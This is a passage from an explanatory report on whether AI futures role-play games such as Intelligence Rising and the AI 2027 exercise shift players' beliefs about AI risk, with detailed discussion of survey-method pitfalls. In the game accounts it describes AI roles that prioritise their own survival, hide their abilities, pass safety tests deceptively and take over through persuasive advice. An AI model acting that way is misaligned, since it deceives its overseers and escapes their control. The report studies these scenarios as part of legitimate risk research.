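The median is the middle answer when all answers are in order, and it can differ from the mean. In the invented game, the mean shift was 9 points but the median shift was zero, because a few players changed their minds a lot and most did not. Neither figure would show this by itself. The median can also move more than the mean. In the Harvard survey, the median risk estimate rose by a whole answer category, from a midpoint of 50 percent to one of 70, while the mean rose by about 6 points.

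Choosing between the mean and the median is harder for timelines. If one player in a group of 12 moves from 2100 to 2040, the group's mean becomes five years earlier even if nobody else changes their answer. A player who answers "never" gives no year to include in a mean, but a median can count that answer as later than any year.

Extreme answers cause another problem, called regression to the mean. People's estimates vary a little at random from one occasion to the next, so someone whose first answer is unusually low will probably give a less extreme one the second time. Suppose a group's average estimate is 30 percent, and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8 when nothing happens in between. If the spread of answers stays the same, people who first say 5 percent will say about 10 percent on average the second time, and people who first say 90 percent will say about 78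 percent.

An organizer who reports that "the skeptics became more worried" may therefore be describing a change that would have happened without a game. The same pattern could make games appear to bring extreme views together. Regression alone does not shift a whole group's average unless the organizers invited people because of their extreme answers. Researchers can check for regression by surveying similar people who don't play, ideally chosen at random, since their answers will regress too.

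### When a game changes how players read the scale

A player might rate their concern about AI at 7 out of 10 before a game, thinking mostly of deepfakes and job losses. During the game an AI escapes human control, and the player now thinks of a 10 as the end of humanity. Afterwards they rate their concern at 6, even though they are more worried than before. Evaluators call this response shift. *Back to the future* (2020) describes the same pattern in training programs, where people can learn something and still rate themselves lower afterwards because they have revised their idea of what there was to know.

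Organizers can estimate response shift, a change in how players understand the rating scale, by adding a retrospective pretest to an ordinary before-and-after survey. For example, a player rates their concern 7 before the game and 6 after it, then looks back and decides that their earlier concern was only a 4 on the scale as they now understand it. The ordinary comparison gives a fall of 1 point (6 − 7), and the comparison with the recalled rating gives a rise of 2 (6 − 4). The estimated response shift is the 3-point gap between the original and recalled ratings. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* uses this calculation and finds larger effects after the adjustment. In *Measuring program outcomes*, Pratt, Mcguigan and Katzev studied 307 mothers in a program to prevent child abuse and found that ordinary before-and-after comparisons understated its effects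 when response shift was present.

Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) trace the method to a 1979 proposal by Howard and colleagues to add the recalled rating to the usual design, and note that some evaluators have since advocated dropping the original pretest. Dropping it would be a mistake for AI futures games, because researchers can't detect the 3-point gap without the original answer. The gap might be response shift, but it might also come from bad memory or a wish to appear to have learned a lot. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* makes a similar objection in research on patients' quality of life.

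Questions that leave less room for reinterpretation are better. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that explicit descriptions of the points on a scale helped reduce response shift. A probability has a fixed meaning, since 30 percent means three chances in ten both before and after a game. But players can still change their idea of the event. Someone who thought "loss of control" meant a crashed power grid may answer differently after watching an AI take over factories, so the survey should define the event both times.

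### Wording can outweigh the game

Question wording may have a large effect even on AI researchers' forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2116 for an almost identical-sounding milestone, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect but can't be sure, because the question about occupations came after questions about specific jobs, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

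A smaller change in wording also changed the answers a lot. Some researchers were asked for the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, and others for the probability that this would happen by certain fixed years. The milestone was 17 years away according to the first group and 34 years away according to the second. If organizers asked one version before a game and the other after it, they could find a 17-year shift in timelines among players whose beliefs had not changed.

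The wording of a question can determine whether the same people seem to have changed their beliefs. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecast for human-level AI appeared to move from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those who gave probabilities for fixed years (p = 0.03) but not among those who gave years for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

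Estimates of extinction risk can depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 percent. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as a game might.

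The format of the answer can greatly change the estimate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, which is more than any game could plausibly move players, so comparing a game that used percentages with one that used "1 in X" would be meaningless.

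Errors can also occur after people have answered. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts, reported that the experts gave a slow-progress scenario for AI a 28 percent chance. The question had asked them to predict how a panel would later judge the pace of progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 28 percent if they expected that share of the panel to call it slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized the wording and the way the institute presented the results. The institute then revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

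Using identical wording before and after a game removes much of this trouble, because a phrase that pushes estimates up will usually do so both times. The results still cannot be compared with those of another game that used different questions, so organizers who want to pool their results would have to agree on the wording before they start.

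## Intelligence Rising: what facilitators saw in players and in themselves

No before-and-after survey of Intelligence Rising has been published, so the fullest account of how it affects people comes from three of its facilitators, who looked back in 2024 on the games they had run. In their 2025 study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues make claims about changes in both the players and the facilitators. The facilitators could report their own changes of mind directly but had to infer the players' from what they saw and heard.

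### The working parts of the game

Two of the four teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget and three scores, for soft power, hard power and cyber power. It takes two policy actions a turn, and the scores affect how well they succeed. Its research goes into the technology tree, which in the online version has two lanes, one for AI that works with language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New applications can bring "concerns", harmful side effects that teams can spend actions on or ignore. Every two turns a dice roll decides the US presidential election, with adjustments for factors such as unrest over unemployment.

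The facilitator also keeps a score for global stability. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by turn four, about eight years into the story. The drop is mostly due to unaddressed concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China. Players therefore spend much of the session watching the world get less stable, at a rate that depends partly on the designers' rules.

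Teams have their own victory conditions, and under some conditions everybody loses. Before the first turn, players see slides titled *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, in which they are promised "dynamics and decision junctures representative of the future of AI tech development" and told that they were chosen for their background in developing or regulating AI. A player who had just read the word "representative" could easily take the game's sped-up progress as a forecast, though the designers did not mean it as one.

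### How the facilitators pooled their memories

The study covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, or almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin ran 20 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, several of them together. All three helped create the game and write the study. They received a fixed fee for games with paying clients, but about half the games were unpaid.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a documentation form after each game, and did so for 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. For games with neither, they had to rely on memory, and some of those games had taken place nearly four years earlier.

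The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation to collect the facilitators' judgments. He gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms, and each independently listed answers to three questions. The facilitators then put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and discussed them.

The facilitators worked separately at first, which is good practice because it stops the most confident person from setting everyone else's answers. But they had been sharing lessons from their games for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among three people who had never met.

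A more serious problem is that none of the three questions was about changes in players' beliefs. The facilitators asked themselves what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviors kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. Their remarks on players' beliefs come in a separate part of the study, for insights that did not fit the main clusters. The forms recorded the group, the main events and the prominence of 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats. So the facilitators had some notes from the time to support their claims about storylines, but apparently no systematic notes on what players believed.

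The study also combines online and in-person games. The facilitators noticed that people were often more engaged in person, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tended to "lose interest or work on emails or something". If the game changes players' minds by engaging them, the two formats could have quite different effects, which a combined impression would hide. The study excludes games with a "policy tree", a feature the designers introduced in 2023, so its findings may not apply to newer versions.

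### What the facilitators saw in players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say it was not obvious to them at the start that a game could produce big changes in players' beliefs. Their claim that it can is slightly more credible because they were not just confirming what they had expected. But the claim is very weak, since it would be true if one player in every ten games changed their beliefs dramatically and nobody else did. The study doesn't report how many players changed their beliefs, by how much, or for how long.

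The facilitators are more specific about transformative AI, which they say the game "normalised" as a possibility that players could discuss openly. Some players may have thought transformative AI was impossible and changed their minds, while others may have already believed in it and found they could say so without embarrassment. A facilitator listening to the discussion would struggle to tell the difference. Being able to speak openly could still matter a great deal inside a government department, but it would not show up as a change in anyone's private estimate.

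According to the study, players generally arrived with some confidence in their beliefs about future AI progress, and the game also led them to appreciate how uncertain that progress is. This seems plausible, but it doesn't imply that players became more worried or came to expect AGI sooner. Suppose one player arrives 95 percent sure that AGI will come by 2035 and another arrives 95 percent sure that it won't. If both leave only 70 percent sure of their original views, the first now thinks AGI by then is less likely and the second thinks it is more likely. A group of players like the first would have shifted in the opposite direction from the one the designers intended.

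The shift in players' attention toward catastrophic risks is hard to attribute to the game alone. Facilitators reported that the early focus on privacy and bias was strongest in games before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that over the same years new players arrived knowing more about AI risk. So the news may have caused part of this shift in later players before they played.

The facilitators report that players' focus usually shifted toward catastrophic risk, and there is no reason to doubt that, but the shift did not happen to everyone. Some players on government teams stayed focused on misinformation, data governance and autonomous weapons even while companies were pursuing the most advanced AI. In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then moved on to other goals.

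Players also frequently pushed back against a future in which a single company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators accept that the players' view of markets might be realistic. They also suggest that players may have had trouble imagining extreme outcomes, and cite the power of the East India Company in the 1700s as a precedent. The pushback shows that players don't accept everything a facilitator presents. But the facilitators discuss it under the heading of "misconceptions", and they describe players who came to take catastrophic risk seriously as having broadened their perspectives. They might be right about both, but facilitators who think this way may be more likely to notice and remember the players who moved toward their own views.

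Influence sometimes ran the other way. The designers added new rules for computing power because a participant asked for them.

### Why no team waited

No team in the study delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, which seems inconsistent with players becoming more aware of catastrophic risk. But the teams knew about the danger, and in almost every game at least one of them championed AI safety, sometimes starting midway through. The facilitators acknowledge that this advocacy could reflect a player's existing views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. Companies typically put most of their research effort into advancing AI, then rushed to add the missing safety technologies near the end or tried to get governments to pay for them.

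The rules explain a lot of this. More than one team often reaches the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe. Suppose two companies are ready to deploy and each has a 70 percent chance of a safe system. If both deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. If one waits, the chance of a good ending rises to 70 percent, but the company that waits lets its rival win. A player who fully believed in the danger might still roll the dice in order to win. Players are also at the end of a long session, and the outcome has no real consequences for them.

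Players were more willing to stop at an earlier stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing development before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe, although they think such caution may be less realistic. A pause at that stage leaves time to check that systems are safe, and no team has to give up a victory that is one dice roll away.

The same tendency appeared in the older versions of the game. Avin and colleagues found that in almost all games players kept pursuing more advanced technologies with all the resources they could spare, even when their value was unclear and even after earlier advances had turned out to be destabilizing or risky.

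### Players in their own words

The earliest feedback from players is positive but vague. Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 that players appeared highly satisfied and that most were interested in playing again. Many wanted to read more about particular organizations, roles or strategies. The feedback also suggested that players found the game's main themes salient and engaged with them more as a result. These themes included cooperation between rivals, the links between near-term and long-term risks, and what it is like to make big decisions under time pressure.

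No figures support these observations. The designers also chose the themes because they found them important themselves, so the players' agreement reflects what the game was designed to be about. Enjoying a game is a poor guide to whether it changed anyone's mind. The players' wish to read more is more interesting, because someone who spends the next month reading about AI governance could change their views a lot, and a survey at the end of the session would miss that change.

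Some players have written about the game. *agi development role playing game* presents a homemade version by someone who played Intelligence Rising with members of several local groups and found it "very entertaining". This is good evidence of enthusiasm, but not of a change in beliefs about AI risk.

Players of an online game run by one of the three facilitators gave more revealing accounts. In that game, the United States spent six years building an agreement to halt most research on more powerful AI and concentrate on safety. The US team then agreed to let Alphabet violate the deal by working on cyber weapons. Alphabet instead pursued AGI openly. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

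One of the US players was unnerved by how easily they had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. When Alphabet made its move, the player had about two minutes to respond and failed to act. The player came away with a gut feeling, new to them, for how mistakes like that could destroy humanity. The player clearly reported a change in risk perception and linked it to a specific moment, but the change was in how vivid the danger felt. The player did not say whether a catastrophe now seemed more likely.

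The same player had realized during the game that a rival's victory was better than everyone losing, but didn't act on this because they thought it would spoil a fun, competitive game. Anyone judging the player's beliefs from the moves alone would have been wrong.

The other accounts are more about tactics. The player who played China concluded that leaders who hide their intentions and quietly build up power can beat leaders who are open about their good intentions. But this player also suspected that real Chinese officials would be less calculating and more concerned with their position at home. Alphabet's player mostly regretted not doing the research in secret, and admitted not understanding how secret actions worked. None of the three gave a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, either before or after the game.

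This game also had an apparent exception to the rule that no team waits. After China had gained a decisive advantage, its player chose to spend years validating safety procedures before fully deploying a set of advanced AI services. A roll of a ten-sided die then determined that the system was safe. China had no serious rival when its player made this choice, so it lost nothing by waiting. One game can't settle the matter, but this one fits the idea that teams rush because they are racing, not because they have stopped worrying about safety.

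### What changed in the facilitators

The facilitators' accounts of themselves are also self-reports, and the facilitators did not record their views in 2020 for later comparison. But these accounts are much more detailed than their impressions of players, and they include some changes that facilitators would not obviously want to report.

The facilitators became much more worried that a race for advanced AI could lead to war. In their games, the losing side often felt justified in attacking because it saw the rival's AI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators now consider such a war a catastrophic risk in its own right, and one that makes an accident with unsafe AI more likely. Fighting can destroy data centers and kill researchers, and it gives each side a reason to deploy AI in a hurry.

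Over the years, the facilitators also became more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guarantees the autonomy of Western states. They argue that losing the race is far better than a global catastrophe if Western countries keep their autonomy and values. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They are unlikely to have wanted to reach this conclusion, so the change was probably genuine.

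The games may not have given them good grounds for this view. The comparison between losing a race and a global catastrophe doesn't depend on anything that happens in a game. The games added the observation that players acting as China tended to prioritize safe AI and were at least as careful as those acting as the United States. But these players were mostly Western, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do.

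The facilitators have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, but they consider the agreement very hard to secure and enforce. If China promised to let Western states build their own advanced AI and then got there first, they think holding it to that promise would take technical safeguards built into the AI systems and outside oversight of their development. Governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever have on some of their most sensitive national security technology.

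Third, they became more uncertain about how things will turn out for humanity. They say they now alternate between pessimism and optimism, and some are more pessimistic than others. But all three are very confident that the world will be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years, and they have little doubt that AI will bring great change.

Running the games also changed the facilitators' ideas about how to influence governments and AI companies. They concluded that providing information or lobbying is not enough, and that the incentives have to change. If they are right, an educational game could change what a company executive believes about AI risk and still have little effect on what the company does.

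It's hard to say how much of this came from the games. The three facilitators work on AI for a living, and they ran the games during four years of rapid progress that included the release of ChatGPT, which they say they had not specifically anticipated. They acknowledge that some of their thinking about rapid progress may come from their other research. People who followed AI just as closely without running games might have changed their minds in similar ways, but there is no such group to compare them with.

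Some of what the facilitators learned may also have come from their own suggestions. The player who attacked Alphabet in the online game had at first considered only anonymous cyberattacks. The facilitator then said in a private call that other countries would condone military force. That ruling may have been reasonable, but if the facilitator later remembered the game as another case of a country using force to stop a rival's AI, they were partly remembering their own suggestion. Nobody knows how often this happened in the 43 games.

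Even if the games did cause these changes, we can't infer from them what a single session does to a player. The games averaged more than four and a half hours, so each facilitator spent roughly 70 to 90 hours running them. Facilitators also saw many different endings, while a player usually sees one.

### The evaluation that has not appeared

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their remarks on players "facilitator impressions" and promise a more rigorous study based on surveys and interviews. In their preprint, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) cited that study as a forthcoming paper by Mani and colleagues. The published version also mentions evaluations the team had already conducted with participants, so at least some data should exist.

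Several other documents mention the same work or something similar. CSER says its evaluations have produced a series of academic publications that will appear "shortly". *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) says that research on the game was ongoing, with more papers to come.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, gave the most detail in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), which Avin signed that June. The report lists a paper in preparation on how well the game communicates global catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behavior. The charity also acknowledged that it had not yet formally published what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019.

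As of December 2026, none of these results seem to have been published, whether as an article, a thesis or part of a charity report. The charity is still active. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* shows its income rose from about £232,000 in the accounts to April 2024 to £306,500 in the year to April 2025.

Readers can't infer the results from the delay. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, but they also run out of time, change jobs or find that too few people filled in the second survey. The charity's records suggest that the data might be patchy. It multiplied 19 recorded games by an assumed average of eight players to estimate that about 150 people took part between November 2022 and April 2024.

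Even incomplete survey data could be valuable. Matched surveys from all 43 games, assuming eight players in each, would cover 344 people. If individual changes in risk estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within games, this sample would be statistically equivalent to about 143 independent people, enough to detect an average shift of 3 or 4 points. Surveys from only 17 games, the number for which facilitators filled in their own forms, would still be enough to detect a shift of 5 or 6 points. A smaller change would be hard to distinguish from chance, but the results could at least show whether the "big changes" that facilitators noticed were common or rare.

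A published evaluation would probably still come from people close to the game. Lara Mani, presumably the first author of the promised paper, helped design the online version. In 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay said it planned to hire outside experts to set up an evaluation process.

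## What players of the AI 2027 exercise and its adaptations report

Nobody has published a study of the AI 2027 exercise like the one the facilitators of Intelligence Rising wrote about their game. As of December 2026, neither the AI Futures Project nor any group that adapted its materials seems to have published a survey of players' beliefs, even one taken only after play. A few players have written or talked about their games, often within days. But people are more likely to write about a game that changed them, and most of these writers were already deeply involved in AI.

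### How the exercise runs

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session in which a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the AI Futures Project. He sat across from the players acting as the US president and his chief of staff, and next to a man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI became more capable, including at training its successors. In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

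The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 because it considers this the last point in its scenario that is close to a robust prediction. After that, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves. Players therefore take over where the forecasters are much less sure, but they have to accept the scenario up to that point, including the date. They can learn how a president might react to a superhuman coder, but not whether such a coder will exist by that date.

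One player acts as the AI and rolls dice at the start to determine its values. Adler had this role, and the dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. He points out that a real superintelligence would probably have made better plans than he did.

Other players in the AI role have surprised their fellow players. In one run, misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. In another, an AI with good values kept announcing that it was hiding its abilities, which horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. These episodes can give players new ideas about what an AI might do, but they come from a person's imagination and are not evidence about real AI systems.

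Dice can settle other events too. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (2024), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast he hosts, Nathan Labenz said that players in his game estimated how likely an outcome was, and the average of their estimates set the odds for the roll. This gives the facilitator less influence than in Intelligence Rising, but it makes events depend on the players' opinions. If a dozen players expect a war, their game will probably include one, and they may feel that the game confirmed their view.

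### Two games at The Curve

Labenz played at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, where two groups tried an early version of the exercise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes the other group's game in *AI 92 behind the curve* (2024). He played OpenAI, starting as Sam Altman, but Altman lost a power struggle on a die roll and Mowshowitz had to play Elon Musk instead. He gave safety only as much attention as he thought Altman would. When OpenAI tried to warn the president about its AI, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. The players agreed on a pause near the end, but Mowshowitz thinks it was too loose to have worked.

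Labenz played the safety teams, the public and the press. The AI passed the safety teams' tests, although it sometimes solved problems in ways they couldn't explain. Labenz could not imagine a test that would justify racing ahead on such a short schedule, since a deceptive AI might pass it too. He asked OpenAI for speed limits, and OpenAI refused because of China. Some of his safety researchers then quit and went to Congress, which formed a committee that did little. Labenz had members of the public protest and bomb data centers, but that didn't slow anything down either.

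The United States and China eventually went to war over Taiwan. The president gave control of the military to the AI, which gained a clear advantage, and China accepted peace instead of using its nuclear weapons.

Both games ended well because the dice had produced an AI with good values. There is little sign that these endings made the players more optimistic, although the experiments on imagination suggest they would. Mowshowitz wrote that a misaligned AI was far more likely in this kind of scenario and that the game would then have ended badly. Labenz introduced his podcast episode by warning that an AI arms race could leave all of humanity worse off. Both men had thought about AI for years and could recognize a lucky roll, but a newcomer might find it harder to discount the ending.

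### Animal advocates in Warsaw

Sentient Futures, which is concerned with the future welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise for the animal advocacy movement. It ran the original game once to learn how it worked, then tried an animal welfare version at a summit. It revised that version for 19 movement leaders, who met in Warsaw in September 2025. The organizers chose people who could influence the movement's direction and matched their roles to their expertise. The roles included governments, AI labs, meat producers, funders and the media. The game had four rounds and took three hours.

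The story began in January 2029, with a Vance administration in the United States. China was introducing an AI-assisted system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. In the first round, the US government banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Advocates ran huge campaigns against the Chinese system in Africa, but consumers cared more about price and availability.

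After the second round, the organizers announced that US labs had developed AGI. Vegan employees at an AI company had gone on strike over the use of its technology in animal agriculture, and the strike had briefly worked. The company could now replace them, and the US government ordered it to fire them. Some advocacy groups received enormous donations from newly rich AI employees, while others lost their nonprofit status. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. By the last turn, the United States and China were close to a world war.

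Sentient Futures calls its starting forecast amateur and says the game was not meant to predict the future. The players' ability to think like their characters limited the results, and the organizers simplified many things to keep the game moving. Next time, they would make players devote more of their actions to animals and fewer to the AI race.

These limits affect some of the organizers' conclusions. They report that every run moved toward conflict between the United States and China, but they had adapted all the runs from a game about a race between those two countries. They also conclude that the early ban on cultivated meat did lasting damage by removing a powerful way to change the food system. That may be true of such bans, but in this game one team chose the ban in the first round, and another team might not have.

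### A 90-minute megagame

A megagame is a large role-play with many teams. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026), a game designer new to AI safety describes a Berkeley preview of D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame. About 40 people played three rounds, in teams such as OpenAI, the US government, "Capital" and "The Public". Teams had no budget or other fixed limit on their actions. For example, the OpenAI team could declare that it was releasing a new model, and the game master decided what happened next.

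The United States and China also went to war early in this game. The public did little except complain for two rounds, then attempted some kind of coup, which the game never resolved. Some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a sentient superintelligence or people misusing powerful AI models. Players who misunderstood the team's role could have left worried about a different danger from the one it was meant to portray.

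One person who had played both games commented that The Endgame taught them about as much as the AI Futures Project's exercise, though it took an hour and a half rather than more than six hours. Intelligence Rising's designers reached a different conclusion when they tried to shorten their own game. If the commenter is right, organizers could run several short games in the time one long game takes.

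But this is one person's tentative impression, and a player can learn something without changing their beliefs about AI risk. The commenter was also frustrated that the results of both games depended on what the game master had time to improvise. Players could learn as much from one game as from the other and still learn some things that aren't true.

### Changes in risk perception

Adler makes the most prominent claim of a change in his June 2025 essay *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He writes that his role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. The title alone doesn't show whether he came to think a disaster was more likely or just pictured it differently.

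His earlier articles give some evidence of his views. In April 2025, he called for a minimum testing period for the most advanced AI and argued that companies should monitor their internal use of AI. Less than two weeks before the essay on the game, he warned that an AI with a survival instinct, the trait the dice gave his character, would be dangerous. So the game can hardly have been what convinced him that AI is dangerous, but it could still have changed his ideas about how a disaster would unfold or how a misaligned AI would pursue its goals.

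Mowshowitz came away thinking that the pull toward trusting AI systems is even stronger than he had realized. Each player has a reason to hand decisions to the AIs, because anyone who refuses will lose to rivals who do it. The AIs don't need to manipulate anybody as long as they seem helpful and aligned. He also thinks that AIs in such a scenario would probably be misaligned, so this change in his view should make a catastrophe seem more likely to him, but he gives no figure.

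His account is better evidence of learning than a general statement that the game was alarming, because he gives a reason that others can examine. His argument doesn't depend on the final die roll and would apply to real companies if they faced similar competition. It could still be wrong, for instance if governments agreed on limits that everyone could verify.

The designer who tried The Endgame reports a larger change but can't credit it to the game. The designer admits that a month earlier they hadn't fully understood how serious the AI safety problem was. They wrote this only days after the preview, so other things they learned that month could easily explain the change. They also think that watching an AI shift the balance of power teaches people something that gloomy blog posts don't, which is a plausible reason to run games but is a prediction about other players.

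One player in Warsaw said the game made them sad. This could reflect a greater fear of AI, but the player had also just spent three hours watching food security and war take priority over animal welfare.

### Timelines

No player seems to have given a date for AGI both before and after any of these games. This is not very surprising, since players who know that the organizers chose the pace of progress have little reason to treat it as new evidence.

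The reported shift closest to a change in timelines came from a player in Warsaw. According to Sentient Futures, the player said that normal campaigning methods had lost their power and had not had time to work. This shifted the player's view toward a "rapidly closing window" for influencing the future of animals.

The player might now expect AGI sooner, which would be a change in timelines. Or they might expect AGI at the same time as before but now think that campaigns take too long to succeed by then. The second reading seems at least as likely, since the player talked about campaigns running out of time. Either way, the window closed in the game partly because the organizers had AGI arrive halfway through.

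Sentient Futures paraphrased this remark, one of several it selected for publication, and doesn't report how many players agreed. The organizers also recommend that, before the game, hosts email players an article about how animal advocates could respond to transformative AI. If the Warsaw players received it, some may have begun to change their minds before they arrived.

Mowshowitz found that the game depended heavily on when AI gained particular abilities, especially superhuman persuasion. This could lead a player to pay more attention to the order in which AI acquires abilities without expecting any of them sooner.

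### Policy preferences

Mowshowitz also changed his priorities somewhat. People who worry about AI often look for ways to rescue a situation that is going badly. After the game, he stressed that they must also avoid ruining one that would otherwise go well. How much this matters depends on how often things would go well by default, and players can't learn that from the game because its organizers decide which goals the AI might have.

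Labenz opposes an AI arms race with China, but the game probably didn't give him that view. He and his podcast guest, the journalist Robert Wright, had discussed the subject before the conference. He also says he had some scary demonstrations from the previous day in mind as he played. He was struck that the players gave the United States only about an even chance of winning the war. If that is accurate, a strategy of racing until China gives in looks much riskier. But the estimate came from people at an AI conference, not from a study of the two countries' armed forces.

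The Warsaw players mostly talked about what their own movement should do. One thought it should plan around what will work in the next five years instead of what worked in the past ten. Another saw room for more cooperation with farming technology companies, for example on breeding and welfare monitoring, but found relying on that alone unsatisfying. A third said that the animal organizations in the game had been badly underprepared and that similar games could be used to test strategies. These comments are about changes in the movement's strategy and don't cover what the players want governments to do about AI.

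### Two premises and two lessons about a pause

One player compared two runs of the AI Futures Project's exercise that started from different premises. In the first, the US government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The agreement resembles "Plan A", a proposal for delaying superintelligence that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, has discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

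In the second run, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as people would expect, and the AIs won easily.

The player concluded that China has much less leverage than the United States to bring about a pause. In the first run, China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal. If negotiations fail, the United States can keep racing from a position of strength and accept some risk that AI takes over, so China would agree to almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. But when China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't worried about losing control.

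Playing only the first game could easily have left someone thinking that a pause was achievable, while playing only the second could have left them thinking it was hopeless. Either belief would have come largely from the game's premise. The first game's premise is that a US government wants a pause and is good at negotiating one, which may be the hardest part of the plan to achieve. An easy win is therefore no evidence that a real government would try the plan. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

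The two results might also differ for reasons unrelated to leverage. The AI's goals come from a random draw, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous AI in the second game. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the story began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. With one run of each version, nobody can separate these explanations. The argument about leverage is more convincing than the results because it rests partly on the American lead in computing power, which people can check without playing.

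The player's other lessons depended on AIs being very persuasive, and the player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games. In the second game, AIs that were very persuasive but not yet superhuman could effectively take over early, because everyone with power eventually relied on AI advisers. The US labs missed the danger because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misbehavior, which the AI avoided. The player came away wanting AI systems that avoid undue influence over their users, and noted that good tests for persuasion and power-seeking don't really exist.

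## What policy professionals recommend in AGI crisis exercises

Most of the players who wrote about the AI 2027 exercise were already deeply involved in AI. RAND's Day After AGI exercises also bring in people with careers in national security or economic policy, including former deputy secretaries, military officials and civil servants. RAND's after-action reports contain far more policy recommendations than the AI 2027 players' accounts. But they record what participants said during an exercise, not what they thought beforehand.

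### A mock meeting of the National Security Council

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials on the National Security Council who advise the president. Each participant speaks for a department but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held the job or always defend the department's interests. The exercise uses a version of the "Day After" method, which RAND researchers developed earlier for defense planning.

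In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. The participants ask questions, and the facilitator leads a discussion of their objectives, options and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually bad, and the group discusses what to do next. Participants then look back at their first response, and in some runs they also work backwards from the crisis to find what the government could have done to prevent it. Apart from the crisis, participants assume the world is much like today's.

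The whole exercise takes two hours, leaving less than an hour for each turn. That is enough time to learn what experienced people ask for first, but not much time for anyone to rethink their views about AI.

Notetakers record the issues, capabilities and "playbooks", or response plans, that come up, and RAND analysts pool the notes from several runs of the same scenario. The notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implies, so some recommendations are partly RAND's inferences. For example, when participants wondered whether the government could shut down only the riskiest robots and control systems, the analysts inferred that the government would need to know which ones were in use across the country.

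The reports usually count the exercises in which a point came up, rather than the people who made it. If a point came up in all four runs of a scenario, as few as four participants may have made it.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

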